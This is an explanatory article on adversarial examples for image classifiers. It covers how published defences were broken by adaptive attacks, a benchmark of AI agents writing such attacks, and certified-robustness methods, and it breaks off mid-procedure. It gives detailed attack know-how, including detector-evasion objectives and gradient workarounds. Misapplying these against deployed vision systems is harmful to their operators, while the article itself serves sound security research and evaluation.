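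Defense-GAN, for example, replaces each handwritten digit with the closest image that a generator network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found images from the generator that were close to the original digit but got the wrong label. A perfect version of the defence would leave these images unchanged. The real version finds the closest image only approximately, which happened to disrupt this attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images.

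A simpler reformulation is enough when the cause is overconfidence. One CIFAR-10 network in the AutoAttack tests had vanishing gradients, and Croce and Hein found that dividing its logits by a constant made PGD effective again.

### What makes an attack adaptive

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, with knowledge of how the defence works, and is limited only by the threat model. If the designers later change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues compare this to a final test on data not used in training.

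An attack is not adaptive just because it uses BPDA or averaged gradients. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found that designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without considering what kind of attack their own defence required. AutoAttack is not adaptive either, because it runs the same procedure against every model.

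One of the defences they studied, "The Odds are Odd", shows why an attack's objective has to fit the defence. It is a detector that adds random noise to each image and rejects the image if the gaps between its logits change too much. It catches PGD's adversarial examples because PGD makes the model far more confident in the wrong label than it is about ordinary images. It also catches examples from attacks that look for the smallest change, because these lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise flips the label. The designers had also tried averaging PGD's gradients over the noise, but the model was still abnormally confident about the resulting examples.

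Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image xₜ from another class and tried to give the altered image the same logits:

minimise ‖z(x + δ) − z(xₜ)‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

The designers had reported that the detector caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of its examples, or 10% in a more elaborate version with ten kinds of noise. When the team also averaged the new objective over the noise, the detector caught none.

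Another of the defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its inventors designed it to make the gradient useless. Even within a change of 0.1% to the image, the loss stays roughly level and then jumps, so the gradient at one point describes only a tiny plateau. Tramèr and colleagues recovered the general slope by averaging the gradients at 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image. Their attack reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

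Croce and Hein had tested a version of the same defence on which the FAB attack found no adversarial examples. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.5%. A standard attack can therefore expose most of a defence's weakness and still overstate its remaining robustness.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy worked against all the defences they studied. Their attacks were nevertheless simpler than the designers' own and used only known techniques. The researchers usually targeted one or two important parts of a complicated defence and added terms to the objective only when the simple attack failed.

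### Warning signs

Some results are impossible if an attack is working properly, so they show that the evaluation is unreliable even before anyone finds a better attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a black-box attack should never reduce accuracy further than a white-box attack. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy under its white-box attack for a version with adversarial training. But a black-box attack, using adversarial examples made on a different network, reduced the same model's accuracy to 67%. BPDA, a white-box attack, later reduced it to 30%.

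Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best attacks that reuse adversarial examples made for another network typically succeed less than half the time, so the failure of such an attack is weak evidence for any claimed accuracy below about 50%.

For similar reasons, a single-step attack should not beat a multi-step one, and random changes should not find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses. Tramèr and colleagues tried random changes on a classifier of handwritten digits that combined several networks with random sampling. After a few thousand tries per image, accuracy had dropped below 50%. The cause was the classifier's own randomness rather than a bad gradient. On any given run it mislabelled 5% to 10% of unaltered digits, so an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the classifier failed.

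Another test is to vary the attack budget. Accuracy under attack should never exceed clean accuracy or rise as the budget grows, and at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 it should be no better than guessing. The digit classifier's designers had published attacks at that budget that did not reduce its accuracy to zero.

Evaluators can also test an attack on a case where they know an adversarial example exists. They keep the defended model's encoder and retrain its last layer so that some point within the budget is certain to get the wrong label. They then run the attack exactly as in the real evaluation. If it often misses these examples, its failure on the original model is weak evidence of robustness. Finding them is only a minimum requirement, since the real adversarial examples may be harder to reach.

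None of these tests can prove that a defence is robust. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the published evaluation of "The Odds are Odd" contained no clear warning sign, partly because it reported little beyond detection rates.

### The record of broken defences

Three large studies re-examined published defences between 2018 and 2020. In the 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues tested nine uncertified defences from one machine-learning conference that were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

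By 2020 nearly every paper proposing a new defence attempted an adaptive attack on it, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 recent defences from three leading conferences, covering a range of strategies, and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below the published figure. They sent their results to all the designers before publishing. One group did not reply, and the others accepted that the attacks worked.

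Croce and Hein, also in 2020, re-tested 49 models with AutoAttack, without adapting it to individual defences. Accuracy was lower than reported for all but one model. It fell by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. In the worst case, the accuracy of a network for handwritten digits fell from 64% to zero. They also tested nine models with random components. Accuracy was lower for all nine, and by more than 10 points for seven of them.

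The table gives an example of each main cause, with accuracies at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255.

| Cause | Defence | Reported | After the stronger attack | Attack by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random gradients | Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Vanishing gradients | PixelDefend, which cleans the image | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
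| Jagged loss | k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Misleading objective | Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.6% | Croce and Hein |

Feature scattering has usable gradients, but attacks that maximise cross-entropy miss many of its errors. In Croce and Hein's tests, its accuracy was 64.4% under APGD with cross-entropy and 37.3% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss.

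Weak attacks also do harm when designers train against them. In Athalye and colleagues' tests, adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy under attack from 47% to 30%. Its training had used the inventors' weak attack, and the network never learned to resist a strong one. k-Winners-Take-All also made adversarial training worse.

The errors also distorted comparisons between defences. Among the CIFAR-10 models re-tested at 8/255, the two with the highest reported accuracies, 68.7% and 66.9%, fell to 36.5% and 26.9%. Both ended below Mądry and colleagues' much older network, which scored 44.0%.

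These studies show that publication at a leading conference, even with an adaptive test, was poor evidence that a defence worked. They do not give a failure rate for defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and Croce and Hein could test only models they could retrain or get from the designers. Tramèr and colleagues also stress that some of the ideas behind the defences may still have merit in another form.

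### One faulty line

More recently, a single faulty line of evaluation code made a weak defence look strong. Sabre, which a leading computer security conference accepted in 2024, cleans each image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Its designers reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that the code wrapped the cleaning step in BPDA even though the step was already differentiable, which replaced a useful gradient with a much worse one. When that line was corrected, the measured robust accuracy fell to zero.

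Sabre's published results already contained warning signs. Its accuracy was about 93% at a perturbation budget of 0.5. On a benchmark of spoken commands, the defended model scored higher under 20 steps of PGD (95.7%) than without an attack (83.6%). Sabre's designers also described it as robust to adaptive attacks, but they meant only that AutoAttack had done no better than PGD.

They responded with three revisions, and Carlini broke each with a change of about one line:

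- The first revision added a rounding step with a hand-made smooth gradient, which pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. BPDA, now actually needed, brought the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 100%. On MNIST, where the revised defence turned every pixel black or white, the attack succeeded on 21% of images, compared with 13% in earlier work that used such rounding alone.
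- The second revision rounded the values inside the cleaning network, so the gradient was exactly zero and accuracy appeared to be 90%. Carlini ignored the rounding while computing the attack and restored it for the final measurement, which gave 0%.
- The third revision removed the rounding, and PGD then raised the accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of PGD's steps, and accuracy dropped to 4%.

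The reviewers could have caught the original problem without running any code. Carlini gave GPT-4 a published evaluation checklist and a screenshot from the Sabre paper, directed it to particular passages, and asked what looked wrong. GPT-4 identified both impossible results.

### AI agents as attackers

Finding a flaw in a paper is easier than writing the attack that proves it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do both. An agent receives a defence's description and code, and has to produce adversarial images. A program can score the agent simply by measuring the defence's accuracy on those images.

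For an earlier version of the benchmark, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) started from 612,495 papers and narrowed these to 211 different defences with public code. They could run the code for only 46 of the papers, mostly because the rest depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. These 46 papers gave 51 implementations, and the team added 24 from a self-study course. The course versions also implement published defences, but in code rewritten to be as simple as possible.

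A combination of the strongest agents broke 87% of the course versions and 37% of the research versions. Claude Opus 4, the best single model named in the results, broke 79% and 30%. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke almost as many of the course versions (75%) but only 13% of the research ones. The two groups of defences use similar ideas, so the gap between them probably reflects the difficulty of working with messy research code more than a lack of skill at attacking defences.

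AI models have become far more capable since these tests, so the 37% figure from 2025 does not show the limits of current agents. Even that figure weakens the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The claim holds for a fixed procedure such as AutoAttack, but an agent can read the description of a defence and design an attack for it.

The success rates need careful interpretation because some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models may have seen in training. However, the team found that giving an agent the paper describing the attack hardly improved its results. They also warn that breaking their implementation of a defence does not prove that the original defence is weak, because they may have chosen poor settings.

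### Recent defences for pretrained encoders

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute for large encoders such as CLIP, so several groups have built test-time defences, which correct each image or its features at inference. Test-time counterattacks (TTC), for example, slightly alters every suspicious image to move its features away from where an attacker may have put them. These defences face the same difficulties as the older preprocessors, and their designers now usually test for those difficulties.

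*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) proposes a defence that compares the features of an image with those of five flipped or rotated copies. If the differences point in nearly the same direction (an average cosine similarity above 0.85), the defence treats the image as adversarial and shifts its features along the average difference. Under ten steps of PGD at 4/255, CLIP with this defence classified an average of 80.9% of images correctly across 13 datasets, compared with 33.1% for the best earlier test-time defence in the comparison.

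On unaltered images, however, the defended model was right only 60.2% of the time. On six of the datasets, raising the attack budget from 4/255 to 0.5 increased accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7%. Both results are impossible under an effective attack. Su and Balogh argue convincingly that PGD pushes the features directly away from the correct class, and that the defence uses that direction to identify the correct class. When they stopped PGD at the first wrong label, accuracy fell to 54.1%. A targeted attack, which does not aim away from the correct class, reduced accuracy to 35.4%.

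They then developed two adaptive attacks. The first is designed to avoid triggering the correction, and it reduced accuracy to 24.3% on a different set of six datasets, compared with 76.7% under PGD. The second deliberately triggers the correction and maximises the loss of the whole defended model, averaged over random transformations. It reduced accuracy to 7.2%. A corresponding attack reduced TTC's accuracy from 16.5% to 1.3%.

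Su and Balogh correctly describe the remaining robustness as nontrivial and better than TTC's. But a CLIP encoder with ordinary TeCoA adversarial training averages 6.8% on the same six datasets in their own PGD tests, so the defence's apparent advantage of about 70 points over adversarial training has almost disappeared. They also count in the defence's favour that the attack takes 0.65 seconds per image, about four times as long as against TTC. Athalye and colleagues reject this kind of argument, because a defence does not become more robust when an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

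*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) edits one layer of CLIP's image encoder so that the shift in internal signals that attacks typically cause produces a strong response in a chosen direction. If the response exceeds a threshold, the defence alters the image slightly to repair its features. The paper also tests older defences against stronger attacks. Under a targeted version of APGD from AutoAttack at 4/255, TTC and the newer ET3 averaged at most 0.6% accuracy in each of four groups of datasets. The paper's own defence kept 35.3% accuracy on everyday objects, down from 57.2% under PGD.

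Their adaptive attack maximises

L(z(x + δ), y) − β · max( p(x + δ) − τ, 0 ),

where z gives the edited model's logits and β sets how strongly the attack avoids the detector. On ImageNet at 1/255, the defence had 39.6% accuracy with β = 0, 34.0% with 0.01, 27.2% with 0.1 and 34.7% with 1. The true figure is probably well below 27.2%. The attack ran for only ten steps, and the team tried only three positive values of β. The objective also leaves out the repair step. Without the defence, CLIP classified just 0.3% of images correctly under the attack with β = 0.1, so the repair step is probably responsible for most of the images that survived. An attack that computed gradients through it would aim at exactly those.

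A learned stand-in can replace a part of a defence that has no useful gradient. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, studied systems that find faulty products by measuring how far the features of each image patch lie from those of a few good examples. The closest example can switch abruptly as the image changes, which makes the gradient too erratic for an attack. They trained a small network to predict the distance and attacked that network instead. The attack cut the system's AUROC on one benchmark from 97.5% to 25.8%. (AUROC is the chance that a faulty item gets a higher fault score than a good one, so 50% is guessing.)

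Khan and Krawczyk's defence, which shifts the image at random and cleans its features, raised the score under attack to 76.2%. An adaptive attack that averaged over the shifts and used BPDA lowered it to 67.1%, which they take as evidence against gradient masking. On a second benchmark, however, the adaptive attack was slightly worse than the ordinary one at fooling the detector, which scored 62.5% under the adaptive attack and 61.8% under the ordinary one. It was also clearly worse at disrupting the detector's ability to locate faults. An attacker with more information should never do worse, so the adaptive attack had not found the most damaging changes on that benchmark.

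### The argument for guarantees

These failures are the main argument for certified defences. On a CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 values take up to 17 whole brightness levels, which makes about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted images. AutoAttack examines a few thousand of them. Following the gradient is far more efficient than random sampling, but only if the gradient points in a useful direction, which gradient masking prevents. A proof bounds the model's output over all the permitted images at once, so it doesn't depend on an attack finding the adversarial ones.

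The attacker also has the advantage of going second, because designers have to finalise a defence before others can study it. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to rule out all of them. Attacks on Sabre succeeded four times in a row. By contrast, a certificate for an image holds even against attacks that people invent later.

Adversarial training, by contrast, has held up well under re-testing, although it comes with no proof. Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences and could not reduce the robustness claimed for either of the two based on adversarial training. When Croce and Hein re-tested Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, its robust accuracy fell from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%. The best network on the same benchmark fell from 62.5% to 59.5%, and an adversarially trained ImageNet network lost 5.8 points. Later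 networks are more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% in 2024, and used AutoAttack in their original evaluation.

This record is good evidence that adversarial training makes networks much harder to fool, and the lack of a certificate is not a good reason to treat such a network as no safer than an undefended one. But the record covers only training on strong multi-step attacks that maximise the classification loss. Feature scattering is also a form of adversarial training, and it lost 24 points. Thermometer encoding and k-Winners-Take-All were also combined with adversarial training, and both undid much of its benefit. A new variant therefore has to survive years of attacks itself before it can be trusted as much as the original.

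Even a loss of three percentage points matters for some uses. On CIFAR-10, it means that about 300 of the 10,000 test images had seemed robust but were not, and nobody could have said in advance which ones. A good record against past attacks also does not limit how much accuracy a defence could lose to the next one.

One network in Croce and Hein's re-test does have such a limit. Its designers trained it on handwritten digits in a way that makes proofs possible, and a verifier showed that at least 93.32% of the test images are robust at a budget of 0.3. The designers had reported 96.38% under attack, and AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%. Future attacks can therefore succeed on at most another 64 of the 10,000 images. The network was also the most robust of the nine digit networks under AutoAttack, so in this case provability did not come with lower measured robustness.

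Choosing between a guarantee and a higher measured accuracy is more difficult on harder images. The certified CIFAR-10 network whose guaranteed accuracy almost equals its accuracy under attack guarantees 35.3% at 8/255, less than half of what Bartoldson and colleagues measured for their network. Certificates also have weaknesses. A user who prefers the guarantee gives up a good deal of probable robustness for a figure that no later attack can lower.

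## What does a robustness certificate prove, and how is it computed?

A robustness certificate for an input x is a proof that a classifier f gives the same label to every permitted version of x:

for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, f(x + δ) = f(x).

The words "for every" separate a certificate from a test, because no number of failed attacks proves the statement.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, distinguish verification from certification. In verification, someone fixes ε and a program tries to prove the statement for that ε. In certification, the program returns a radius, meaning some ε for which the statement holds. They also point out that robustness and certifiability are different properties. Even if a network resists every small change, there may be no way to prove it. A linear classifier always has an exact certificate, but its radius may be tiny.

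All the methods work with the margin m(x), the predicted class's score minus the largest other score. The label cannot change while the margin is positive, so it is enough to prove that

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of m(x + δ) > 0.

Finding this minimum exactly is NP-complete for ordinary networks, and the known exact methods can take time exponential in the network's size. But a certificate needs only a provable lower bound above zero. Researchers obtain such bounds by tracking the possible values through the network (bound propagation), by building networks whose output can change only slowly as the input changes (Lipschitz-bounded networks), or by averaging the classifier's answers over random noise (randomized smoothing).

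### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in the network with a range. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each range by its midpoint μ and half-width r. A layer that multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds a bias b produces ranges with

midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r,

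where |W| contains the same weights without their minus signs. Most networks then apply ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU never decreases, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends of each range. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. It has two hidden units,

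h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

and its margin is m = h₂ − h₁ − 0.1. On the unaltered input, h₁ is 0.3, h₂ is 0.7 and the margin is 0.3.

The budget lets x₁ vary from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3. So h₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and h₂ lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The lowest margin these ranges allow is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.1, so IBP cannot certify the input.

That worst case is impossible, however, because h₂ is 0.5 only when x₁ is 0.4, and h₁ is 0.5 only when x₁ is 0.6. The ranges leave out the fact that both units depend on the same x₁. In a deep network, this error grows from layer to layer. Gowal and colleagues avoid it in the last layer by bounding the difference between two logits, instead of bounding each logit and then subtracting.

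### Linear bounds

CROWN and similar methods keep more information. For each unit, they find one linear function of the input that is never above the unit's value and another that is never below it. When they combine units, terms that depend on the same input can cancel.

In the example, x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are positive throughout the permitted region, so ReLU leaves both unchanged. The margin is therefore

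m = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 = 2x₂ − 0.1.

Its lowest value, at x₂ = 0.1, is +0.1. This is the true minimum, and it proves that the input is robust.

The linear bound is exact here only because neither ReLU switches between its two pieces. Suppose instead that the value z entering a ReLU can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. The method then has to enclose the bend between straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the curve,

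ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l),

and the lower line can be any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1.

To see the effect, move the input to (0.5, 0.4), keep the budget at 0.1 and subtract 0.58 instead of 0.1 in the margin. Now x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, so the upper line for h₁ is 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.075. Only this line matters, because a larger h₁ lowers the margin. Substituting it gives

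m ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.655,

which is −0.03 at its lowest point, x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3. Intervals do worse, with a bound of −0.18. The true minimum is +0.02, so the input is robust but neither method can prove it.

### Branch and bound

A verifier can settle such cases by splitting the problem. In the modified example, only h₁ is undecided, which leaves two cases:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and m = 2x₂ − 0.58. Since x₂ is at least 0.3, the margin is at least 0.02.
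- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₁ = 0 and m = x₁ + x₂ − 0.58. Since the inputs add up to at least 0.7, the margin is at least 0.12.

The margin is positive in both cases, which certifies the input.

Branch and bound repeats this on a large scale. The program computes a bound for the whole region, splits the region if the bound is too loose, and drops every case in which the margin is provably positive. It stops when no cases are left, when it finds an adversarial example, or when time runs out. Such a verifier is complete, meaning that it would always reach the right answer given unlimited time. But 30 undecided ReLUs can produce more than a billion cases, so the program needs tight bounds to drop most of them early. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with linear bounds.

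De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, allowed such a verifier up to ten minutes per image on a seven-layer network. The verification runs took from less than eight hours for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to about 12 days for ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

The verifier's success depends heavily on how the network was trained. De Palma compared two networks with the same architecture on the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images, at a perturbation budget of 2/255. The verifier certified 1.2% of the images for a network with ordinary adversarial training and 64.4% for one trained with certification in mind. At 8/255, the figures were 0% and 35.8%. The adversarially trained networks scored lower because their bounds were too loose for the verifier to finish its proofs in the time allowed. They were not more vulnerable, since they did better under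 AutoAttack at both budgets.

### Certified training

Certified training changes the weights so that a verifier's bounds become tight. Gowal and colleagues do this with intervals. For each training image, they build a set of worst-case logits, using the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class. They then minimise

κ · L(ordinary logits) + (1 − κ) · L(worst-case logits).

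Training starts with κ = 1 and a budget of zero. The trainer slowly lowers κ to ½ and raises the budget to its target, because training with the full budget from the start is unstable. The network gradually learns weights for which the intervals lose little precision. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this method raised the best certified accuracy for a single network from 21.8% to 32.0%. The team also trained the first network with a meaningful certified accuracy on 64 × 64-pixel ImageNet images. It reached only 6.1% at a budget of 1/255, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

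Training with intervals lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Intervals overestimate the damage that an attacker can do, so the training guards against changes that cannot occur and suppresses useful signals. An attack can underestimate the damage because it may miss the worst change. The true worst-case loss lies between the two estimates, and more recent methods combine them.

CC-IBP mixes the two margins. If an attack brings the margin down to m_attack and the interval bound is m_interval, the training loss uses

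(1 − α) · m_attack + α · m_interval.

In the first example, a perfect attack finds a margin of 0.1, while interval bounds give a margin of −0.1. With α = 0.25, the network would train on a margin of 0.05. MTL-IBP, a closely related method, mixes the two losses instead of the margins.

SABR uses the attack to decide where to compute the intervals. It draws a small box around the adversarial example, shifted if necessary to stay within the budget, and propagates only that box. Suppose the attack on the same example finds (0.5, 0.1), and each side of the small box is a fifth as long as that of the full region. The box is then centred on (0.5, 0.12) and extends 0.02 in each direction. Intervals give a lowest margin of 0.06 in this box, compared with −0.1 for the full region and a true minimum of 0.1.

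A low training loss under these methods does not prove that the model is robust, because the methods deliberately leave out part of the permitted region or give it less weight. This does not weaken the certificates, which come from a verifier that checks the full region after training. The attack only helps to choose the model's weights.

According to Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, methods that use linear bounds during training consistently perform worse, even though these bounds are tighter than intervals and would seem a more obvious improvement than adding attacks. Melis et al. cite an explanation from earlier work that tighter bounds make the loss jump more abruptly as the weights change, which makes it harder to minimise.

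The newest methods also use an adversarially trained network as a teacher. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to match the teacher's features, while Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT trains it to match the teacher's output probabilities on adversarial examples. The table gives the certified accuracies that Melis and colleagues list, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets. TinyImageNet is a benchmark of small photographs in 200 classes.

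| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 56.0% (67.5%) | 35.3% (48.5%) | 19.8% (26.8%) |
| SABR | 63.6% (77.9%) | 35.3% (52.7%) | 21.0% (30.6%) |
| MTL-IBP | 64.4% (78.8%) | 35.4% (54.3%) | 27.7% (36.0%) |
| CC-Dist | 64.6% (81.6%) | 35.5% (55.1%) | 27.9% (43.8%) |
| AD-CERT | 65.1% (79.2%) | 35.8% (53.7%) | 28.2% (40.1%) |
| SortNet | 56.9% (67.7%) | 40.4% (54.8%) | 18.2% (25.7%) |

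Adding attacks to the training helps a lot at small perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it raises certified accuracy by eight or nine points and accuracy on unaltered images by ten or more. At 8/255, certified accuracy has barely changed since plain IBP, and almost all of the gain is in accuracy on unaltered images.

The ranking of the newest methods is uncertain. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in their own set-up, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 59.8%, nearly five points below the published figure. A half-point lead may therefore reflect training details rather than a better method.

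SortNet, which does best at 8/255, does not rely on bounds of this kind. Its architecture limits how fast the output can change.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

If the designer knows L for the function F that computes the logits, a certificate follows from the margin. In the ℓ2 norm, a change of length ‖δ‖ moves the list of logits by at most L‖δ‖. The most damaging movement lowers the winning logit and raises the runner-up by the same amount, which reduces the margin by √2 · L‖δ‖. The label therefore cannot change within the radius

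R = m(x) / (√2 · L).

The constant L holds for every input, so the designer needs to compute it only once. An ordinary run of the network then gives the margin, so certifying each input takes almost no extra computation.

It is hard to find a small L that is provably correct. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. In the ℓ2 norm, the constant of a layer that multiplies by a matrix W is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector, and the constant of ReLU is 1. If each of 20 layers can double the length of a change, the product is about a million, which makes the certified radius too small to be useful. The true constant is usually much smaller, because the changes that one layer stretches most are rarely those that the next layer stretches most.

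In the two-input example, by contrast, the product is exact. The hidden layer lengthens every vector by √2, whatever its direction, and the final subtraction can add at most another factor of √2. The margin can therefore change at most twice as fast as the input. Since the margin is 0.3, the certified radius is 0.15, which is also the true distance to the decision boundary, at x₂ = 0.05. (The formula here is the margin divided by 2, without the √2, because the bound applies to the margin itself.)

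Designers exploit this by building networks from orthogonal matrices, which leave the length of every vector unchanged. Each layer then has a constant of 1, and so does the whole network. Brau and colleagues group the methods by how they enforce the constraint:

- A penalty in the training loss pushes the matrices towards orthogonality. It usually gets only close, so the bound is not strict.
- A formula turns freely chosen parameters into an orthogonal matrix. This is exact, but the trainer has to evaluate the formula at every step.
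- The optimiser moves only along the set of orthogonal matrices, so the weights stay orthogonal throughout training.

A Lipschitz constant L of 1 is useful only if the margins are large enough. Multiplying the logits by 100 does not help, because it also multiplies L by 100. For the same reason, *LiST* (2026) treats the temperature, a constant that divides the logits during training, as part of the Lipschitz constant. The network has to learn to separate the classes, so the training loss penalises every image whose margin is below √2 · Lε.

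Brau and colleagues illustrate the difference with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network classifies it with a margin of 10.2, but an ℓ2 change of about 0.07 reduces that margin to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a margin of only 0.34 on the same image, yet its certified radius is about 0.24. A large margin is therefore no evidence of robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is also known.

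Until recently, most of these networks were small. The one that Lai and colleagues published in 2025 has 68 million parameters in its CIFAR-10 version. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, reached two billion. They replaced convolutions, which combine neighbouring parts of an image, with a shift that moves some of the features by one position. They prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with its sign reversed. The shifts and orthogonal matrices keep the Lipschitz constant at 1. The optimiser keeps the matrices orthogonal as it updates them, apart from small numerical errors that it corrects after each pass through the data.

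The table compares the two designs in the ℓ2 norm. Both CIFAR-10 networks were trained with extra images from an image generator, but on ImageNet only Lai and colleagues' network was.

| Network | Parameters | Unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Lai and colleagues | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
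| ImageNet, Lai and colleagues | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |

The larger networks gain about five points on unaltered images but much less in certified accuracy. The improvement is greater at an ℓ2 budget of 1 on ImageNet, where a two-billion-parameter LipNeXt network certifies 22.4% of the images, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network of 51 million parameters. Hu and colleagues say the gains from size have not yet levelled off, but going from one to two billion parameters added about one point, and in a test with 400 ImageNet classes, going from 64 to 128 layers added nothing. More data may matter as much as more parameters. Brau and colleagues cite an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%.

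Transformers, the architecture behind most language models and many image encoders, do not fit this approach. Their attention layers multiply the input by quantities that depend on the input, so no single constant limits how fast the output can change. Some researchers have replaced attention with versions that have a Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

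### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. It takes any classifier f and builds a new one, g, that returns the class f chooses most often when someone adds random noise to the input:

g(x) = the most probable value of f(x + noise).

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each entry of the image. The certificate applies to g, not to f, which may remain as fragile as before.

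Let p be the probability that f returns the winning class on a noisy copy of x. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that g keeps its label for every ℓ2 change shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. If p is one half, the radius is zero.

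The proof considers the worst classifier that is consistent with p. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around it, and f gets 1% of that cloud wrong. When the attacker moves x by δ, the whole cloud moves with it. The probability of the winning class falls fastest if all the errors lie as far as possible in the direction of the move, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. That boundary is 2.33σ away from x, because 1% of a normal distribution lies beyond 2.33 standard deviations. After the move, the distance has shrunk by ‖δ‖, and the probability of the winning class is still at least

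Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, the worst arrangement of errors leaves the winning class with a probability of 91% after a change of length 0.5, 63% after a change of length 1, and 50% at the certified radius of 1.16. Since no other arrangement gives a lower probability, the winning class keeps its majority under any f for changes shorter than this radius.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone. For any change longer than the radius, some classifier has the same p at x but loses its majority. A particular network may well be more robust than its certificate indicates, but showing that would require knowing more about the network than p.

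Smoothing is closely related to the Lipschitz approach. Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹(p) is a Lipschitz function of the image, with constant 1/σ. The noise therefore limits how quickly this function can change, as designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks do by constraining every layer.

The choice of σ involves a trade-off. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides details that f needs. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images, because an ordinary network has never seen such input and classifies it poorly. Their results on ImageNet show the cost. The table lists each σ with the ℓ2 radii at which it certified the most images:

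| σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 |
| 1 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

### Sampling, confidence and abstention

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most frequent class.
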